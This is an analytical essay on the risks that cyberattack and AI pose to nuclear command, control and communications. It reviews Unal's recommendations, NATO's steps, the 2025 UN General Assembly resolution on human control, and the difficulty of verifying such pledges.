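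The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarizes a workshop of 30 specialists, who also understood AI to be in use already, mainly in early warning and signals processing. By contrast, Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) sees no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intends to put AI directly into its C3 systems. Shanahan, a retired American general, presumably means newer machine learning, not fixed rules. The statement still seems too strong, because US Strategic Command told the Senate in March 2025 that it saw opportunities to adopt AI and machine learning into the "nuclear systems architecture".

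Old equipment limits how fast nuclear command systems can adopt AI. Hays (2026) notes in *On the Precipice* that many American C3 components used analogue technology and are only now becoming digital. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop thought much of the system was not modern enough to run AI immediately. They saw little danger in using AI for maintenance, but more in using it for war planning, targeting or advice to leaders.

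The military's main argument for AI is speed. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports that Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command said on a panel that AI could find the fastest and most secure route for an order when some channels may be compromised. Another officer suggested using it to predict equipment failures and spot cyber threats. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, had earlier said he would like to offer a president options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours.

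Faster analysis could give a leader more time to think. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, argues that AI in early warning might help prevent escalation, provided governments understand the risks better. But some of the workshop's participants feared that quick analysis would instead encourage quick decisions, and others pointed out that governments can create decision time in other ways that may carry less risk. Senior officers, including the commander of Pakistan's rocket force, made a similar complaint about AI in warfare generally at a defence summit in Singapore in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat*.

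### Who decides what the leader believes?

American officials promise that a human will always make the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that promise does not cover where the human's information comes from. Neuman told the panel that a person must stay involved because, if the data are corrupt, there is no way to tell whether the output is right. But a person who sees only the same corrupt data is no better able to tell.

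Shanahan worries most about AI systems outside nuclear command. An intelligence analyst might use a language model to summarize reports, or image-recognition software might pick out military vehicles in a conventional war. The results could reach a presidential briefing without anyone mentioning that AI produced them. Errors could also build up as one system uses another's output. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, similarly argues that AI's most important effect will be on how people think about escalation and risk, not on who gives the launch order.

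Petrov could doubt the satellites because he knew their faults and could see that radar did not support them. A program that combines data from every sensor into one high-confidence assessment might hide that disagreement. It could also weaken dual phenomenology, since a single flaw in the program could corrupt the satellite and radar reports together, just as an intruder in a shared network could. Designers can reduce this danger by showing officers the separate readings as well as the combined assessment.

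The evidence on automation bias comes mostly from outside nuclear command. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop cited considerable research showing that people will follow a machine's directions even when they can see reasons not to. They also feared that staff would lose skills they no longer practised. Some thought that AI might correct human biases. A program might have warned the controllers in 1983 that flashing lights did not fit a spy plane.

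Shanahan judged in September 2025 that language models were too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have improved a great deal since then, which reduces errors but may make automation bias worse. Petrov distrusted Oko, the Soviet early-warning system, partly because it was unreliable, and people have less reason to check a system that is almost always right.

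AI could also influence a nuclear decision without being used in the command system. Shanahan points out that if AI helped a state track an opponent's submarines and mobile missiles, the opponent might doubt that enough of them would survive to retaliate, and so have a reason to strike first in a crisis.

### Does AI let more people attack these systems?

Unal and Lewis counted criminals, terrorists and lone hackers among the possible attackers, but in a magazine article the same year Unal suggested that only a state could manage an attack. AI might widen the range of possible attackers, since the Federation of American Scientists workshop expected it to make hacking more efficient for both states and other groups.

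If the workshop was right, more groups could carry out lesser attacks, such as stealing a contractor's files. Corrupting a launch decision would remain much harder, because AI does not by itself reveal a secret configuration or give access to isolated equipment. AI may reduce these obstacles over time, since files stolen from enough contractors could reveal part of the configuration.

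## What does Unal recommend, and what have governments done?

Unal's reports contain dozens of recommendations, few of which concern AI directly. The technical ones come mostly from the 2018 paper with Lewis, those about people from the 2022 paper with Cournoyer, and those for NATO from the 2019 and 2020 papers. The recommendations are meant to keep intruders out of nuclear systems, stop leaders from acting hastily on bad information, and keep states from misreading one another.

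### Keeping intruders out

Unal and Lewis want engineers to plan for cyberattack from the design stage until a weapon leaves service. Keeping this up throughout a weapon's service is difficult because software becomes outdated much faster than the equipment it runs. In 2017, journalists reported that the control room of Britain's new aircraft carrier, HMS Queen Elizabeth, used a version of Windows XP, which Microsoft had released in 2001. The Ministry of Defence replied that the systems were up to date and that the new carriers would not use Windows XP once in operation. The carrier has no nuclear missiles, but nuclear-armed submarines also serve for decades.

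Purchasing adds to the problem because defence contracts specify components and software in advance, and some may be obsolete or compromised by the time a supplier delivers them. Unal and Lewis therefore want governments to review large purchases for cybersecurity and to test components under stress and in simulations. They also think contractors should be required to tell governments about breaches. Their best evidence that testing works comes from the National Security Agency's 1997 exercise. After it, the military bought intrusion-detection systems, which helped it identify a real attack a few months later.

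Unal and Lewis also recommend backups, including the existing practice of sending orders and reports by both digital and analogue routes. An intruder in a computer network cannot use it to alter a message on a separate analogue line. A second route helps more against jamming than against deception. If one route is jammed, the other still works, but if the two carry different messages, someone has to know which to believe. Unal and Lewis say that a second route can help to check whether information is trustworthy, but they do not suggest a rule for choosing between conflicting messages. The analogue route may also disappear as engineers replace old equipment.

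### Slowing the decision down

The 2018 paper recommends giving leaders more time to decide, making more people responsible for the decision, and sharing more intelligence with allies so they can help check a warning. Unal and Lewis do not say where the extra time would come from. A government can't lengthen a missile's flight, so if it wants to fire before impact, it can gain time only by detecting and confirming the attack faster. Otherwise it must be willing to wait until the warheads land, which requires weapons and communications that would survive the attack. Adopting that policy would be a change of nuclear strategy, which is a much bigger step than the recommendation implies.

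They also want leaders themselves, not deputies or staff, to take part in exercises that require quick decisions based on uncertain information. This seems sensible for a system like the American one, where a single person makes the decision and cannot rely on a deputy's experience during an alarm. The paper adds that leaders should know how confident their experts are in the weapons' cybersecurity.

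Unal and Cournoyer concentrate on the duty officers who first see a warning. They want training to go beyond checklists and cover critical thinking in a crisis, including how officers can recognize their own biases. Their model is the training of surgeons, who plan for several outcomes and rehearse operations in their minds. The comparison is only partly convincing, because surgeons operate often and find out whether they were right, while a duty officer may spend a whole career without facing a serious alarm.

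They also propose letting officers report through several chains of command, so that no single superior can discard important information. But more channels would carry more false alarms. In 1983 it helped that Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false, could tell his superiors before they acted on it.

### Avoiding misunderstanding between states

Unal and Lewis propose hotlines for cyber incidents. For example, a government that lost contact with its missiles during a crisis could ask its opponent whether the opponent was responsible. The opponent might lie, but it would at least learn that the other side was alarmed. States can also show restraint without an agreement. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Russia cancelled air force exercises and planned missile tests so that the United States would not misread them.

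Hotlines usually connect leaders. Unal and Cournoyer recommend risk reduction centres for officials at lower levels, who use them to exchange routine notices such as warnings of missile tests. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to set up one in each capital. Unal and Cournoyer want similar links between nuclear-armed states and states without nuclear weapons, and point out that Russia and Norway have no such link.

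Their example is the Norwegian research rocket that alarmed Russian radar operators in January 1995. Norway's letter of 21 December 1994 gave the launch site, the areas where parts of the rocket would fall, and a launch period of almost four weeks. Accounts differ on whether the letter got lost in the post or the Russian Foreign Ministry failed to pass it on. A permanent centre would have avoided the risk of losing a letter in the post and could have sent a notice on the day of the launch, but it would have prevented a failure at the ministry only if it had a direct line to the radar operators.

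Afina and colleagues add that states need a clearer idea of what counts as a cyberattack on a command system and which responses international law allows. Otherwise, two governments could use a hotline and still disagree about whether anything hostile had happened.

### The proposals to NATO

Unal's 2019 paper on space has the longest list. Besides secure design for satellites and ground stations, she recommends:

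- a cell that monitors activity in space around the clock;
- a centre of excellence (a NATO-accredited body for research and training) devoted to space;
- links between the space operations centres of all members that have them, when NATO had so far connected only Britain's and Canada's;
- a study of which members NATO relies on for which space services;
- minimum cybersecurity rules for commercial contractors;
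- training in how to navigate without satellites.

Unal leaves open whether NATO should own satellites. The alliance once had its own communications satellites, but its members have shown little interest in a return to NATO ownership.

NATO has since done some of what Unal recommended. It declared space an operational domain four months after her paper suggested doing so, and France now hosts a centre of excellence for space in Toulouse. These steps don't show that Unal influenced the alliance, because she acknowledges that NATO was already planning or discussing some of her proposals. She cites a Reuters report from June 2019 that it intended to declare space a domain.

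The 2020 paper focuses more on priorities. Afina and colleagues acknowledge that NATO cannot defend everything, and they want it to decide where it can tolerate no cyber risk and where it can accept some. They put nuclear command among the areas where NATO cannot accept high risk. This partly makes up for the 2018 paper's lack of any ranking. They also want the alliance to study the cybersecurity of the Soviet-era equipment that some members still use, and to reconsider its arrangements for hosting American bombs as the weapons become more digital.

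### Where the recommendations conflict

Requiring more people to agree to a launch reduces the risk of launching on a false alarm but raises the risk of not responding to a real attack. Suppose each person has a one-in-five chance of accepting a false alarm and a one-in-ten chance of rejecting a real one. If three people must all agree, and they judge independently, the chance of launching on a false alarm falls from 20% to 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), but the chance of not responding to a real attack rises from 10% to about 27% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Three people who hear the same briefing and defer to the most senior would be much less protected against false alarms, and they would still need time to confer.

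The 2018 paper favours involving more people, but in 2022 Unal and Cournoyer say there is no definitive answer to whether to have more people for checks or fewer for speed. Giving up speed for more checks looks better for a state that can still retaliate later from submarines, since mistakenly refusing to launch at once would not leave it defenceless.

Unal and Cournoyer also describe an arrangement that might ease the conflict, although they don't present it as a solution. According to one analysis they cite, the Russian president can order retaliation only after the warning system sends an attack signal that radars have verified. A first strike has no such signal, so the president and the defence minister must order it together. This requires a second person when speed is least needed. The arrangement would not help if the warning system confirmed a false attack. Unal and Cournoyer also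 stress that outsiders do not know whether Russia still works this way.

Governments also face a conflict over software flaws. A government that finds one can tell the manufacturer, which makes everyone safer, or keep it secret for use against an opponent. Unal and Lewis call this a contradiction in governments' cooperation with private companies, but do not propose a solution. Their example is WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers around the world in 2017. It exploited a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had reportedly used in secret. The agency reportedly warned Microsoft, which issued a fix in March 2017, but a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked the agency's tool the next month, and many computers still lacked the fix. Investigators attributed the attack to hackers from North Korea, which, like the United States, has nuclear weapons. American agencies review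 such flaws case by case, under rules that the White House published in November 2017. The paper does not discuss whether flaws that could affect nuclear systems should get special treatment.

Openness also carries a risk, because a public list of weaknesses would help an attacker. Unal and Lewis expect governments to say little, even to one another, though Britain and the United States may be an exception. They want academics and campaigners to press for information and for reassurance that governments are dealing with the problem. Afina and colleagues say more directly that NATO members should publish what they can without breaching security, but they do not explain how to decide what is safe to publish. Governments could more easily meet the 2022 paper's request for more openness about past near misses, since old records reveal less about current systems.

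In the 2019 paper, Unal recommends common standards but acknowledges that they can spread a shared weakness, so she suggests voluntary best practice as an alternative.

### Unal's work at the United Nations

Unal's recommendations as a UN official are more general than those in her reports. At the July 2025 webinar, she said the threat quantum computers pose to encryption requires urgent multilateral cooperation and coordinated national action, according to Youth4Disarmament. The published summary includes no specific proposals from her. She may be less specific partly because UNODA, where she works, serves governments that disagree about what to do.

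It is harder to tell how much Unal contributes to the institution's own documents. The United Nations' *Current developments in science and technology* (2025), dated three days before the webinar, is the most relevant to her unit's subject. It is a report by the Secretary-General on how new technology may affect weapons, security and disarmament. In remarks in April 2026, UNODA (2026) cited the report on "synergies between technologies" and warned that AI, quantum systems and other technologies were changing conflict faster than rules could adapt. Unal had made a similar point at the webinar, but this does not show that she wrote the report or agrees with all of it.

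UNODA also organizes meetings between governments. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes a three-day exchange in Geneva in June 2026 as the first such meeting on military AI held under the UN. According to the agenda, *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (UNODA, 2026), UNODA opened by presenting the General Assembly resolution that called for the meeting and an earlier report by the Secretary-General. The Assembly had asked states to share their views, not to negotiate rules, so the meeting placed no obligations on them.

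### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that the United States and China should "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is a political statement, so it does not legally bind either country. It covers only the decision itself, not the information used to make it.

France and Britain have gone further, saying they will keep humans in control of and involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The word "informing" extends the promise to the information a leader receives, where Unal sees the greatest danger.

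Both pledges appear in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in nuclear C3 adopted on 1 December 2025. The Assembly demands that humans keep control and oversight of these systems. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that the systems will not independently initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons, and to report voluntarily on how they carry them out. It also calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures.

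The preamble lists several dangers that Unal also describes, including intrusion, automation bias and shorter response times. But the Assembly does not ask for secure design, supply-chain checks or more time for leaders. Although "demands" is a strong word, the Assembly cannot compel states to act on the resolution.

The countries with nuclear weapons did not support the resolution. The vote was 118 to nine, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, all nuclear-armed, were among the nine opponents. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, write that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained.

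The American objection is clearest from the US response to a separate resolution on military AI in general, which led to the Geneva meeting. That resolution passed by 167 votes to five, with the United States and Russia among those opposed. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the American delegation said the resolution risked starting down the "unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime". The association considers the American vote against the nuclear resolution consistent with this view.

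The French and British votes are harder to explain, since their own pledge is at least as broad as much of what the Assembly demanded. They may have disliked the resolution's emphasis on the total elimination of nuclear weapons, or other states telling them how to run their command systems. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) argues that the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states limits what the resolution can achieve.

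The Review Conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), due to begin in late April 2026, offered another place to discuss AI. At UNODA's youth forum in October 2025, Patricia Jaworek of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, said that AI risks had begun to feature in NPT discussions. But these conferences make decisions by consensus, and those of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document. Even a successful conference produces only political commitments. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

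### Can anyone verify these promises?

None of these pledges includes inspections or any other independent check, and it would be hard to design one. Inspectors can count missiles, but to confirm human control they would have to examine the software and procedures of some of a state's most secret systems, and what they learned might help an attacker. The state could also change the software after they left.

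Even with full access, inspectors might establish only that a launch requires a person's approval, not whether that person would have the time, information and confidence to refuse. A state could therefore keep its promise formally while its officers accepted all of the machine's output. If governments published their policies, as the Assembly requested, outsiders could at least compare what they claim to do and ask about the gaps. Unal's recommendations do not include a method of verification either.

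Some of her other proposals are easier to check. Governments can test a hotline every day. If a state gives notice of a missile test, other countries can use satellites and radar to see whether the launch matched the notice.
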